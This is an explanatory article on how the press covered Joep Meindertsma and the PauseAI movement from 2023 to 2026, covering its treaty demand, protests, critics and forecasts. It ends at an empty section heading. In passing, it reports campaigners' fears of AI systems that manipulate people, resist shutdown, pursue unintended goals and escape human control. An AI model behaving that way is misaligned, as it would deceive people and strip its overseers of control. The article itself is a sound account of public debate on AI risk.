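# Press coverage of Joep Meindertsma and PauseAI, 2023 to 2026

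## Who Meindertsma and PauseAI are, and how their press coverage can be read

PauseAI is an international protest movement that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers know how to make them safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and journalists have covered it since its first street protest, in Brussels that month. Its members fear that AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Some of the best-known scientists in the field were voicing the same fear in milder words, so reporters had to decide how seriously to take a few volunteers. In 2026 AI companies began to speak of a pause themselves, which is another reason to read the early articles.

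### A software entrepreneur from Utrecht

Meindertsma works with databases for a living. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, he describes himself as chief executive of Ontola, a Dutch software firm, and co-founder of Argu, an open-source platform for online democracy. He had worried about AI for years before he founded PauseAI. His worry began with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

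Meindertsma put his job on hold in 2023. He explained why that June in an interview with the broadcaster Euronews, published as *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023). He said there was a real chance that someone would invent a superintelligent machine, one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, "in the next couple of months", and that he was "quite scared". The concrete danger that scared him most was AI that could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security holes that a program's makers do not yet know about. If governments and companies connected such a system to power grids or weapons, it could shut them down.

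Meindertsma, an entrepreneur, took leave from his company, Ontola, to warn the public about AI, and his profile lists the firm alongside PauseAI. This makes a good newspaper story, but reporters can easily overstate it by saying he dropped his company. He did not come from an AI laboratory, so his predictions of when superintelligence will arrive are those of a well-read outsider.

### Two warnings in the spring of 2023

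The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, had already made the subject news, so Meindertsma did not have to persuade editors that it was. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It did not ask for a pause on other AI research. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

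Reporters focused on the famous signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. Fortune (2023) opened its story of 29 March with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and counted more than 1,100 signatories. The institute's staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter had spread on social media before the embargo ended and that people had maliciously added false names.

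Those answers also cover many of the objections that PauseAI would meet later: that warnings about very powerful AI feed the industry's hype, that other countries would catch up during a pause, and that people who talk about the far future neglect discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru pressed the last point hard. In its full form, it is the distraction argument, which is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, and that AI companies benefit. The institute replied that it worried about both. A reporter looking for a critic of the pause in May 2023 therefore had two months of material to draw on.

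The second warning came on 30 May 2023, when PauseAI was less than a month old. Several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also listed the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader of Meta had signed.

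The Center headlined its release "Top AI Scientists Warn." The German broadcaster DW attributed the warning to executives in its headline, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Both headlines were accurate, but readers are likely to credit scientists with expertise and to wonder about executives' motives.

The extinction statement does not call for a pause, and the companies whose heads signed it went on training larger models. After 30 May, a reporter could therefore present PauseAI's fear as respectable and its remedy as far-fetched in the same article without contradiction.

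### What PauseAI asks for

PauseAI kept the letter's threshold for which AI systems to pause but dropped its time limit. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty, signed by every United Nations member state, to set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve large training runs before they began and finished models before they were deployed.

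Under the treaty nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee that it was safe. PauseAI counted a system as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- its training takes more than 10^25 calculations;
- its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in images, would remain legal. Inspectors would look for forbidden training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres, and governments would encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI acknowledged that controlling the banned systems might prove impossible, in which case the halt would never end. It also anticipated a time when anyone could train a dangerous model cheaply, and suggested that governments consider restricting the publication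 of efficient training methods and even improvements to computer hardware. These last ideas go well beyond anything in the pause letter, and a hostile reporter could dwell on them.

Meindertsma told Khatsenkova that a treaty was needed because companies and countries are both competing and none of them will stop alone. He wanted one government to call a summit.

In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from the public statement it asks supporters to sign. Some readers had taken the word as a prediction that the halt would be short. The group said its position had not changed. The edit still matters when comparing articles, because "pause" in a headline may mean six months, as in the letter of March 2023, or a halt with no end date. Journalists understate what PauseAI wants if they treat the two as the same, and overstate it if they write that the group wants to ban AI.

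### Who speaks for the movement

Early coverage more or less equated PauseAI with Meindertsma, who started it on a Discord server, an online chat space, and recruited the first members there. He no longer runs it, and PauseAI's *About Us* page lists him as founder and chair of the board. In December 2025, PauseAI announced a new chief executive in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer, joined in November 2023 and went on to lead the French branch. By PauseAI's count, French publications had run about thirty articles on that branch's protests, and Fournes had become a regular guest on television and podcasts.

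The change affected who handles press requests. Da Rui and Fournes described the new arrangements in a long mid-2026 post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national branch, and important or national requests go to a communications director. So when Meindertsma is missing from a recent article, the most likely reason is that the request went to someone else, and his absence is weak evidence that reporters have lost interest in him.

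National branches also make news under their own names. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic announced a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported that Pause IA, the French branch, was organising the march to make the familiar demand for an international treaty.

The American case is more confusing. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation, and da Rui and Fournes open their post by telling readers not to mix the two up. Yet PauseAI's website lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, so reporters who write "PauseAI" for either organisation are only partly to blame.

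Some people connected to PauseAI also appear in the press under other titles. Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform public debate about existential risks, and sits on PauseAI's board. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, has funded PauseAI since 2025. Both may be useful sources for journalists, but neither is now an independent judge of the movement.

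### Alarmist, fringe or prescient

Framing is the choice of headline, details, quotes and order that shapes how readers see a subject. Three frames matter most for PauseAI. Readers can look for each one in the headline, the remarks on the group's size, the attention to emotion, the people quoted in reply, and any attempt to test the campaigners' claims.

A journalist treats campaigners as *alarmist* by presenting their warning as out of proportion to the evidence. Typical signs are a mocking headline, a story that dwells on the campaigners' fear and skips their reasons, and a critic's reply with no scientist quoted in support of the campaigners. A mention of fear is weak evidence by itself, because Meindertsma volunteers that he is scared and the reporter may just be quoting him accurately.

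Writers who call a group *fringe* are judging its people more than its argument. They mean that the people are few, odd, or out of step with everyone who knows the subject. The usual evidence is a headcount, which needs careful reading. *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report on a February 2026 protest in London from Transformer, a publication that covers AI, put peak attendance at an estimated 300. It called the numbers "tiny" beside the city's largest recent marches, but added that they were far larger than at a PauseAI protest the summer before. Both comparisons are fair, and cutting either would have changed the story. Other published figures count members, supporters or volunteers rather than protesters: Khatsenkova wrote of nearly 300 members in June 2023, PauseAI wrote of more than 600 in September 2025, and da Rui and Fournes claim thousands of supporters and volunteers.

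Coverage treats the campaigners as *prescient* when it credits them with having been right before others were. To do this, a journalist has to connect an earlier warning, with its date, to something that happened afterwards. Sympathy or a quotation from a professor who shares their fears is not enough. Meindertsma's June 2023 interview shows why the date matters. Nobody built a superintelligence within the couple of months he mentioned, but his fear of AI that finds unknown security holes had no deadline, and later reporters could compare it with events. An accurate account of his record has to include both remarks.

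Khatsenkova's article gives mixed signs, because it is cautious and fairly friendly to PauseAI but tests very little. The full headline is a question about extinction followed by "This activist group believes so", which attributes the claim to the group. She gives the group's size without comment and lets Meindertsma describe his fear. She then mentions the extinction statement and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who had acknowledged a possible "existential" threat, so Meindertsma does not look alone. She also reports the view that AI is too undeveloped to threaten humanity, and says that the extinction statement was mocked by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who thought that technology leaders were overpromising their product. But nobody in the article answers PauseAI's own proposal or examines the forecast of a couple of months.

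### What counts as coverage

The kind of article matters as much as its tone. For a profile, the reporter spends time with one person, so the article normally covers that person's childhood, work and feelings. A protest report is short, depends on an event, and routinely gives a headcount. Profiles and protest reports are the best evidence of how journalists saw the movement. Opinion pieces by outsiders show what one commentator thought. Articles by the campaigners show only that an editor found them worth printing. The best-known campaigner article, *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction* (Barten and Meindertsma, 2023), ran in TIME but belongs with the movement's own statements.

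PauseAI's website has a press page that mixes all of these together, along with podcasts and debate evenings. The page is useful for finding articles but unreliable as a sample, because the group chose the entries and had no reason to look hard for unfriendly ones. Da Rui and Fournes's post about their press success needs the same caution, since they wrote it to raise money. They mention coverage of the London protest by the BBC and MIT Technology Review. They also count international newspapers that used photographs of its placards to illustrate stories about public concern over AI, which is a much weaker sign of interest in PauseAI. The group also pays attention to how it is portrayed, and the same post lists coverage that presents its members as Luddites, meaning enemies of technology, as a warning sign.

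Podcasts make up a good part of Meindertsma's public record, but they are a poor guide to what the press thought of him. He can talk at length in them, often to a host who invited him out of interest in the subject. He may even have written the introductions himself, since the podcast directory brapodd.se describes Ontola and Argu in nearly the same words as his GitHub profile.

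## 2023: the first profiles and the Dutch argument over extinction risk

PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, during an event on AI. Politico covered it on 24 May under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels". The wording of the article's web address, which may come from an earlier headline, describes anti-AI protesters ("well five of them") descending on Brussels. *Press Materials & Media Coverage*, PauseAI's own list of articles, gives the title as "Anti-AI protesters descend on Brussels", without the number. Politico's headline fits the fringe frame because readers learn that the group is rag-tag before they learn why anyone would want to pause AI.

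The same year, WIRED published "Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction". The headline identifies the group by its cause and doesn't mention its size or appearance.

### Euronews, 14 June

The headline of Khatsenkova's report for Euronews attributes the claim about extinction to the activists, but the line beneath it introduces the story as "the most recent in a series of alarms raised by experts" in AI. A reader who saw only the top of the page could have taken PauseAI for a group of scientists. Nothing in the article supports describing PauseAI as a group of experts. Khatsenkova calls Meindertsma a software engineer and the director of a technology company, and she does not name any AI researcher among the nearly 300 members.

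She reports the members' belief that AI systems could soon outsmart and manipulate people, and could resist being shut down. She then gives Meindertsma's forecast of a couple of months, with the remark that a superintelligent machine would be "the end of humanity as we know it". His fear about security holes follows directly, and the article doesn't separate the two fears. Within a few sentences it moves from software that finds such holes to a superintelligence that shuts down power grids. But an AI could be very good at finding security holes and mediocre at everything else. Meindertsma made that distinction himself in a later interview, and it matters for judging his record.

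Near the end of the article, Khatsenkova gives one sentence to unnamed sceptics, who doubt that AI is advanced enough to be a threat and call biased and incorrect answers the bigger problem. The last person she quotes is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who calls regulation "essential".

Meindertsma had asked the European Union to lead an international summit at which governments would agree on a moratorium. The British government hosted a summit that November at Bletchley Park in England, but the summit produced no moratorium. The Islington Tribune, a local London newspaper, covered PauseAI's protest outside the venue.

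### The campaigners' own case in TIME

TIME published an article by Otto Barten and Meindertsma in mid-2023, before the summit. The article let them set out their full reasoning, whereas a news report would have had room for only a few sentences of it.

Their argument starts from human-level AI, which could do most mental work as well as people can. AI research is mental work, so such a system could improve AI, and the improved system could do so again. Barten and Meindertsma expected this loop to end in a superintelligence able to carry out almost any goal, whether by hacking computers, persuading people or paying them. It could drive people to extinction without hating them, as a side effect of pursuing some other aim, just as people have driven animal species to extinction by growing food.

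AI companies hope to prevent this through alignment, or making an AI act according to human values. Barten and Meindertsma gave two reasons to doubt it. People do not agree on values, and Altman may want something different from a superintelligence than a textile worker in Bangladesh does. Developers also cannot yet make large models reliably pursue the goals they intend, since models sometimes pursue the wrong goal once they leave training. Engineers usually fix such problems by trial and error, but after a first failure with an uncontrolled superintelligence there might be no chance to try again.

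They ended by demanding a ban on models more powerful than GPT-4. Regulators would adjust the limit on computation as training methods became more efficient. The United States and Britain, where the leading labs were, could act at home almost at once, and other countries could sign a treaty at the British summit.

The weakest step is an analogy with chess. Barten and Meindertsma wrote that someone who plays Magnus Carlsen cannot predict his moves but can predict the result. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the article also appeared, objected that the more intelligent side can lose if it starts from a worse position. He wrote that he could beat the chess program Stockfish if it played without its queen. The prediction about Carlsen also rests on his record of victories, and there is no record of conflicts between people and superintelligent machines. Another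 reader answered that an AI would start with advantages in speed and knowledge. As the objection shows, the analogy assumes the point in dispute, but this does not mean that people would win.

In the article, the two men wrote only that AI "may be getting close to human level already" and gave no forecast of a couple of months. They did not discuss biased algorithms, privacy or lost jobs, the kinds of harm that Dutch critics of the extinction warnings cared about most.

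### The argument in the Netherlands

Dutch supporters of a pause had spoken up before PauseAI existed. Van der Meulen, a cybersecurity expert, welcomed the pause letter in a newspaper opinion piece, *Verstandig, een rem op de ontwikkeling van AI* ("Sensible, a brake on the development of AI"), and called AI that escapes human control an existential danger. *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an interview in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, presented two researchers there, Wim Nuijten and Daniel Kapitan, as supporters of a pause. The Belgian site of Computable, a computer industry trade publication, described the people behind the extinction statement as a good part of the AI elite and not "gekkies" (crackpots). Editors in the Low Countries could therefore find respectable people who shared Meindertsma's fear.

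Computable (2023) had already published the opposing case on 7 June 2023, in a long interview with Roel Dobbe. Dobbe is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology who studies the safety of automated systems and helped to build the AI Now Institute in New York. He argued that AI developers, and the companies that profit from AI, had hijacked the discussion of its dangers.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI, Dobbe called him a hypocrite. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru after she and her colleagues warned about large AI models, and Hinton had not defended her. He was now telling CNN that such concerns were less existential than his own.

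Dobbe then said that talk of superintelligence benefits leading researchers, who can ask for more money to repair the technology they built, and companies, which can persuade officials that adoption is unavoidable and that only the companies understand how to regulate it. Meanwhile, he said, existing harms go unaddressed: data centres' energy use, election interference, the neglect of minority languages, and the psychological damage to poorly paid workers who label training data. He also cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, as a warning of what happens when a government loses control of its own systems.

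This distraction argument combines a claim about attention with one about motive. The claim about motive is hard to use well because people can make it about almost any proposal. For example, one reader of the interview commented that the standards Dobbe wanted would also suit the big technology companies, which can meet them far more easily than newcomers can. The claim about attention is easier to test, but Dobbe gave examples of neglected harms rather than evidence that warnings about extinction had caused the neglect.

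Felienne made a related point in *The robots are coming…*, a column for the Dutch radio station BNR, asking why the European Commission was suddenly talking about extinction instead of the concerns it had discussed before. Walraven (2026) repeated the argument in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, published in the Flemish magazine Apache in November 2026.

### A petition with less extinction in it

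In mid-June 2023, campaigners presented the Dutch parliament with a petition called "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"). Nearly 600 well-known Dutch people signed it immediately, among them the writer Bas Heijne and the columnist Sander Schimmelpenninck. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, named two founders: Kees Verhoeven, a former member of parliament for the liberal party D66, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the VVD, another liberal party. The article did not mention Meindertsma.

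Verhoeven and Thiessen wanted European rules before the end of the year, with the Netherlands in the lead. They asked every ministry to work out where AI would have a fundamental influence and called for more research. They compared AI with the early internet, arguing that policymakers would have done far more about market power, privacy, cyberthreats and disinformation if they had known then what they know now.

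Meindertsma's part became clearer in November, when *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"; Van Heezik, 2023), in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, described him as one of the initiators. Meindertsma said he had written a first version that gave existential risk more space. Fewer people would have signed that version, so the initiators moved the emphasis to existing risks such as prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy, but kept the term "existential risk". Van Heezik called the result a kind of Dutch compromise.

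Even so, two organisations that had campaigned on technology and rights for years refused to sign: Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam research institute, and Bits of Freedom, which defends digital rights. Van Heezik attributed their refusal to an allergy to existential risk among such groups, but he quoted neither. His explanation is plausible. In July, the Dutch public broadcaster HUMAN interviewed Waag's director, Marleen Stikker, for *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023) ("It is time to get rid of our techno-fear"), and asked whether people should worry that AI would soon lead a life of its own. "Nonsense," she said. Three years later, Bits of Freedom was still putting present harms first in *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026) ("Now that the AI monster is turning on its maker").

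Meindertsma's change of emphasis was ordinary coalition politics, and he told a journalist about it openly. It also gave critics a reason to suspect that he cared mainly about extinction and mentioned present harms to win signatures. But the refusals are hard to reconcile with the distraction argument. A campaigner against extinction was helping to demand action on prejudice and privacy, and two organisations devoted to such problems declined to join. They may have feared that joining would make the extinction warning more credible, but in this case the quarrel itself reduced support for the demand for rules.

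Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied for the government on 7 July in a long letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2023). The petitioners had called on politicians to take control, and she wrote that the government was doing so. She cited the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, and a treaty that the Council of Europe was drafting. The petitioners wanted people to know whenever AI had produced a text or was talking to them. Van Huffelen made a narrower promise to examine how every decision could include a statement of whether it rested on an algorithm or risk profile. She also pointed to an existing research programme with a budget of 87 million euros, chiefly for trustworthy and explainable AI. Meindertsma had helped to obtain a government response within a month,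 but it did not mention extinction, the subject that had led him to found PauseAI.

### De Groene Amsterdammer, 30 November

Two national newspapers also covered the movement. PauseAI lists an AD article without a date and an NRC article from 2023. Pakhuis de Zwijger, an Amsterdam debating centre, mentioned in its advertisement for a talk by Meindertsma that NRC had written about him and other activists the month before. Neither the list nor the advertisement shows how the newspapers portrayed him.

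Van Heezik's article is the most substantial Dutch coverage from 2023, but PauseAI is only a small part of it. He wanted to explain how the fear of extinction had spread from philosophers and Silicon Valley to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who had quoted the extinction statement in a speech before the Bletchley summit. The introduction refers to a "strong lobby" and says that, according to critics, the lobby mainly serves the interests of Big Tech.

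Van Heezik traces the funding in some detail. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had set aside almost half a billion to recruit talent to work on dangerous AI, and students could receive fellowships of $80,000 a year. The foundation also funded American think tanks whose experts advised politicians and even drafted legislation. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supported several institutes, including Barten's Existential Risk Observatory. Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic, which marketed itself as the safe AI company, so public concern about safety could also benefit their investment.

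Van Heezik reports no payment from a billionaire to Meindertsma or PauseAI. He connects them through the ideas of Nick Bostrom, who had influenced both Meindertsma and Barten. Van Heezik writes that such followers do not always realise that technology billionaires founded and funded Bostrom's institute at Oxford. This is misleading, because Bostrom founded the institute himself as a research centre of the university, although wealthy technology donors did support it later. Van Heezik's evidence of a well-funded network is strong for the think tanks and for Barten, but for PauseAI in 2023 he shows only shared ideas and acquaintances. He also states that the funding does not prove a conspiracy, since the billionaires compete with one another.

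Dobbe, again the main critic, told Van Heezik that superintelligence was a convenient way for companies to shift attention from current problems to possible future ones and so avoid regulation. Van Heezik gives two examples in support. Sunak had promised research into AI safety while saying that Britain would not rush to regulate. OpenAI, according to a TIME investigation, had successfully lobbied the EU to keep ChatGPT out of the AI Act's "high risk" category while Altman was discussing the dangers of AI with politicians.

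Both examples are good evidence about Sunak and OpenAI, but they do not apply well to PauseAI. Van Heezik writes that the existential-risk approach favors long-term safety research over regulation, but PauseAI was asking governments to ban the companies' next generation of models. He mentions PauseAI's protests at OpenAI in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London without explaining this demand. Readers who knew about it might have wondered why a company would welcome a distraction that involved calls to ban its products.

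Dobbe's second criticism was about alignment. He said nobody can build safety into a machine, because safety depends on how people use it: "There is no safe atomic bomb. Not even a safe hammer." He meant this as an objection to the existential-risk movement. But Barten and Meindertsma had also rejected alignment as a reason to let the companies continue, so Dobbe and Meindertsma were closer on this point than the article suggests.

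In response to the distraction argument, Meindertsma said that people worried about existential risk "also have a keen eye for the other dangers". That may be true, but Dobbe's complaint, which can also be true, was about what the public and politicians end up discussing, not what such people care about. Meindertsma could have made a stronger reply by citing PauseAI's own demand for a ban, but Van Heezik does not quote him doing so.

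Meindertsma did better on the question of proof. Dobbe and other critics said that no scientific evidence supported the extinction scenarios, and Meindertsma asked how much that mattered "given the seriousness of the risks". He thought it was enough that the scenarios were conceivable. That is a reasonable case for research and precaution, but a worldwide halt is costly, and justifying it requires some estimate of how likely the disaster is.

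The two men nearly agreed about the crisis at OpenAI that November, when the board fired Altman and rehired him within days. Meindertsma saw it as proof that the industry was divided between people who wanted to make money and worried scientists, and he had been pleased when the board appointed an interim chief executive who feared AI. Dobbe had little sympathy for the safety team's outlook, but he too thought that some at OpenAI had wanted to commercialise less hastily.

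Van Heezik's article favors the critics. It ends with Dobbe on what he calls "safety washing", and Whittaker, other researchers and a Los Angeles Times columnist support him. But Meindertsma gets to respond several times, and the editors printed his warning about hacking in large type. De Groene presented PauseAI's founder as part of a movement that had become too powerful, whereas Politico's headline six months earlier had presented PauseAI as a rag-tag group.

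### A couple of months, then a year

In these interviews, Meindertsma said that highly capable AI might arrive soon. In June he saw "a real chance" of a superintelligent machine within a couple of months. In November, Van Heezik paraphrased him as saying that an AI that could end humanity might exist within a year. Neither system appeared within the period he gave.

Meindertsma hedged both times, and an estimate can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. But he gave no checkable number, and neither reporter pressed him for one. The couple of months in his earlier forecast had passed by the end of November, so Van Heezik could have asked him about it. His answer would have told readers more about his judgement than his fluency with "p(doom)", the jargon for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Instead, the article presents the new forecast on its own. Van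 Heezik does quote Yoshua Bengio, whose uncertainty was easier to defend than Meindertsma's dates. Bengio thought current systems were far from an existential danger but was unsure about "one, two, five years" ahead.

In November, Meindertsma made his hacking warning, which had no deadline, more specific. He told Van Heezik that it could come true relatively soon, without superintelligence. An AI would only have to beat a good hacker at finding security holes, he said, and then anyone could write a virus that disabled most of the world's devices. No such virus has appeared, but his failed forecasts about superintelligence are not evidence of whether one will.

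In TIME, Barten and Meindertsma also predicted that measures that looked unrealistic in 2023 "could rapidly gain support" as AI improved. It took three years for a leading AI company to move in their direction. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a "pause button" for the most advanced systems, Nieuws.nl reported in *Anthropic wil ‘pauzeknop’ voor geavanceerde AI* (2026). The company wanted the world to be able to pause, which is less than the immediate halt the two men had asked for.

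## 2024 and 2025: protest reports abroad and interviews in the Netherlands

The longer articles of 2023 introduced PauseAI through Meindertsma, describing his fears and what he had read. In 2024 foreign reporters usually wrote about the movement because it had held a protest, and they quoted people who attended. They were more likely than before to mention Meindertsma only in the last paragraph or not at all.

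### Outside OpenAI, February 2024

On Monday 12 February 2024, Elmore's PauseAI US and a group called No AGI protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The organisers had planned a general protest against OpenAI, but a more topical subject emerged in January. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed a ban on military use from its usage policy. Within days, news broke that the Pentagon was a client.

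VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* is mostly about AGI. Dozens of people urged OpenAI's engineers to quit, and Elmore asked for "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". She said she would also be happy if OpenAI stopped working with the military. She saw the deleted ban mainly as evidence that the company's promises did not bind it, and compared it with Altman's claim in June 2023 that the board could fire him, which turned out to be wrong that November.

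The VentureBeat article does not mention human extinction, which PauseAI's members feared. Its most detailed account of what might go wrong comes from Sam Kirchner of No AGI, who feared that people would lose the meaning they find in work once machines did everything. He preferred research on whole brain emulation, or reproducing a human brain in software. VentureBeat explained that PauseAI would accept AGI if developers could make it safe, but that No AGI would not accept it even then.

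Other editors gave the military more weight. Of the six headlines about the protest that PauseAI lists, four mention the military or the Pentagon, two mention AGI, and none mentions extinction. Bloomberg's newsletter of 13 February had the headline "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work". Futurism's headline, "AI protesters swarm OpenAI HQ in San Francisco", gives no reason for the protest, and "swarm" overstates a protest by a few dozen people. NewsBytes wrote that the protesters were calling for an "AI boycott", although the organisers had asked for a halt to AGI and an end to military contracts. According to PauseAI, the Japanese broadcaster NHK also covered the protest, but the list does not show what its report emphasised.

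A PauseAI member objected to the label "anti-AI" in a comment on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The member wrote that the group was "anti-AGI" and that many of its members thought of themselves as technology optimists.

The emphasis on the military, however, came from the organisers. The day after the protest, Elmore explained in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, that ending the Pentagon contract had been the "small ask", a limited, topical demand that gives reporters a reason to come. The "big ask" was always to pause AI, and she believed that most onlookers would never know about anything else. That may have been true of people walking past, but those who saw only Bloomberg's headline would have learned of the small ask instead.

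The news peg also caused accuracy problems. Elmore's first press release accused OpenAI of changing its charter, the document that sets out its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She corrected the text before the protest and told the protesters about the mistake. One of them still accused her of misleading people, but she denied doing so on purpose. The word "Pentagon" also suggests weapons. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, which relied on VentureBeat for much of its story, added that the work reportedly concerned cybersecurity, a detail missing from VentureBeat's report. The Decoder also called AGI the protesters' "main concern", which was a fair summary of the big ask.

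### Thirteen countries and fourteen cities

PauseAI timed its next large protest, on 13 May 2024, for the week before the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to the meeting at Bletchley Park. In *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, Gordon (2024) reported for TIME on protests in thirteen countries. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted fourteen cities. The figures are compatible, since the United States had protests in both New York and San Francisco. PauseAI also counts thirteen countries and probably supplied the numbers, since no reporter could have attended every protest.

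Neither figure shows how many people came. Gordon saw about 20 in London, and KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported about a dozen in San Francisco. Gordon included both a list of countries, which makes PauseAI look like a worldwide movement, and a headcount, which makes it look tiny, and called the movement "small but growing".

Her report is sympathetic. Gideon Futerman, a student at Oxford, told the crowd outside Britain's technology ministry that AI companies had mistreated their workers and stolen other people's work. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said that demand for her work had fallen since ChatGPT came out, but that she was protesting mainly because she feared more dangerous systems to come. Neither protester fits the distraction argument well, because both talked about harm that AI companies were already doing.

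Gordon also gave the protesters' fears some expert backing. She cited a report commissioned by the American government that compared the arrival of advanced AI with that of nuclear weapons, and she named Hinton and Bengio as scientists who thought extinction possible. She quoted an opposing view from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that people were "exploiting the fear about the technology". LeCun had said this to WIRED the previous December and was not responding to PauseAI. Nobody else in the article assessed whether a pause would work.

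The demand sounds milder in TIME than in PauseAI's own material. Gordon wrote that the protesters would let development continue if companies agreed to thorough safety testing. On its page for the protest, PauseAI (2024) asked policymakers not to let any company build a superintelligence. It also wanted restrictions to apply before training began, so testing a finished model would come too late.

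KQED, the public broadcaster in San Francisco, described the protesters' demand as a "measured pause". OpenAI was presenting a new version of ChatGPT that same morning and did not respond to KQED's questions. Liron Shapira, a spokesperson for PauseAI, said that AI was "only a few more steps of progress" from exceeding human intelligence. KQED said that PauseAI was "not alone in its concerns" and cited the declaration that 28 governments had signed at Bletchley Park. The declaration warns of catastrophic harm, but it does not support PauseAI's call for a pause, because the governments promised instead to study and manage the risks.

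KQED's report ends with a written statement from Meindertsma. He called for an international treaty and said that the 22 people in the room in Seoul were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race", but this time he gave no date for a catastrophe.

DailyAI, a website about AI, came closest to asking whether the campaigners might be right. It noted that protests had helped to bring about action on nuclear weapons and climate change, but thought world leaders accepted those dangers more widely. The article ends by asking whether the fears will prove unfounded or whether the protesters will one day say "We told you so." It leaves that question open, which neither Politico's headline nor De Groene Amsterdammer's article had quite done in 2023.

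In February 2025 PauseAI coordinated another international protest, which it describes as larger. PauseAI's press list includes a report in Westminster Extra, a local London newspaper.

### A split over tactics

WIRED covered the May protests in an article by Matt Reynolds headlined *Protesters Are Fighting to Stop AI, but They're Split on How to Do It*. The magazine had introduced PauseAI in 2023 by describing its cause, whereas Reynolds reported on disagreement among the protesters.

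In the interview, Meindertsma argued for binding treaties and described the Bletchley declaration as a small first step. He cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. Both show that governments can agree to give up a technology, and they banned the lasers before armies had used them widely. But industry could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals and few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas advanced AI is worth far more to the countries that would have to give it up.

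The protests showed signs of a split. In San Francisco, people carried placards telling OpenAI's staff to quit their jobs, while Meindertsma was addressing ministers. Elmore later said she had expelled the founders of Stop AI, including Kirchner, because they favoured breaking the law, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Meindertsma has also written that protests are a small part of PauseAI's work and that most of its results came from volunteers who lobbied politicians. Emails to members of parliament rarely make the news, so a reader who knew PauseAI only from the press would have had a lopsided view of its work.

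People who shared the fear of extinction also disagreed about when to ask for a pause. In the discussion under Elmore's post, one participant quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of AI. Shulman thought that a pause would achieve much more later, when the danger was closer, and that campaigning for one in 2023 or 2024 would use up political support that would be more useful for other measures. Elmore answered that nobody can time such demands reliably and that the public would become more supportive of a pause as the idea became more familiar. Shulman had made an exception for a binding agreement among the great powers, which is close to the treaty PauseAI wants. His objection therefore applies more to asking early than to the treaty.

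This was a harder challenge to PauseAI than LeCun's. Because LeCun rejected the premise, readers could only choose whom to believe, whereas a critic who accepted it would have had to explain what was wrong with the plan.

### Interviews with the founder

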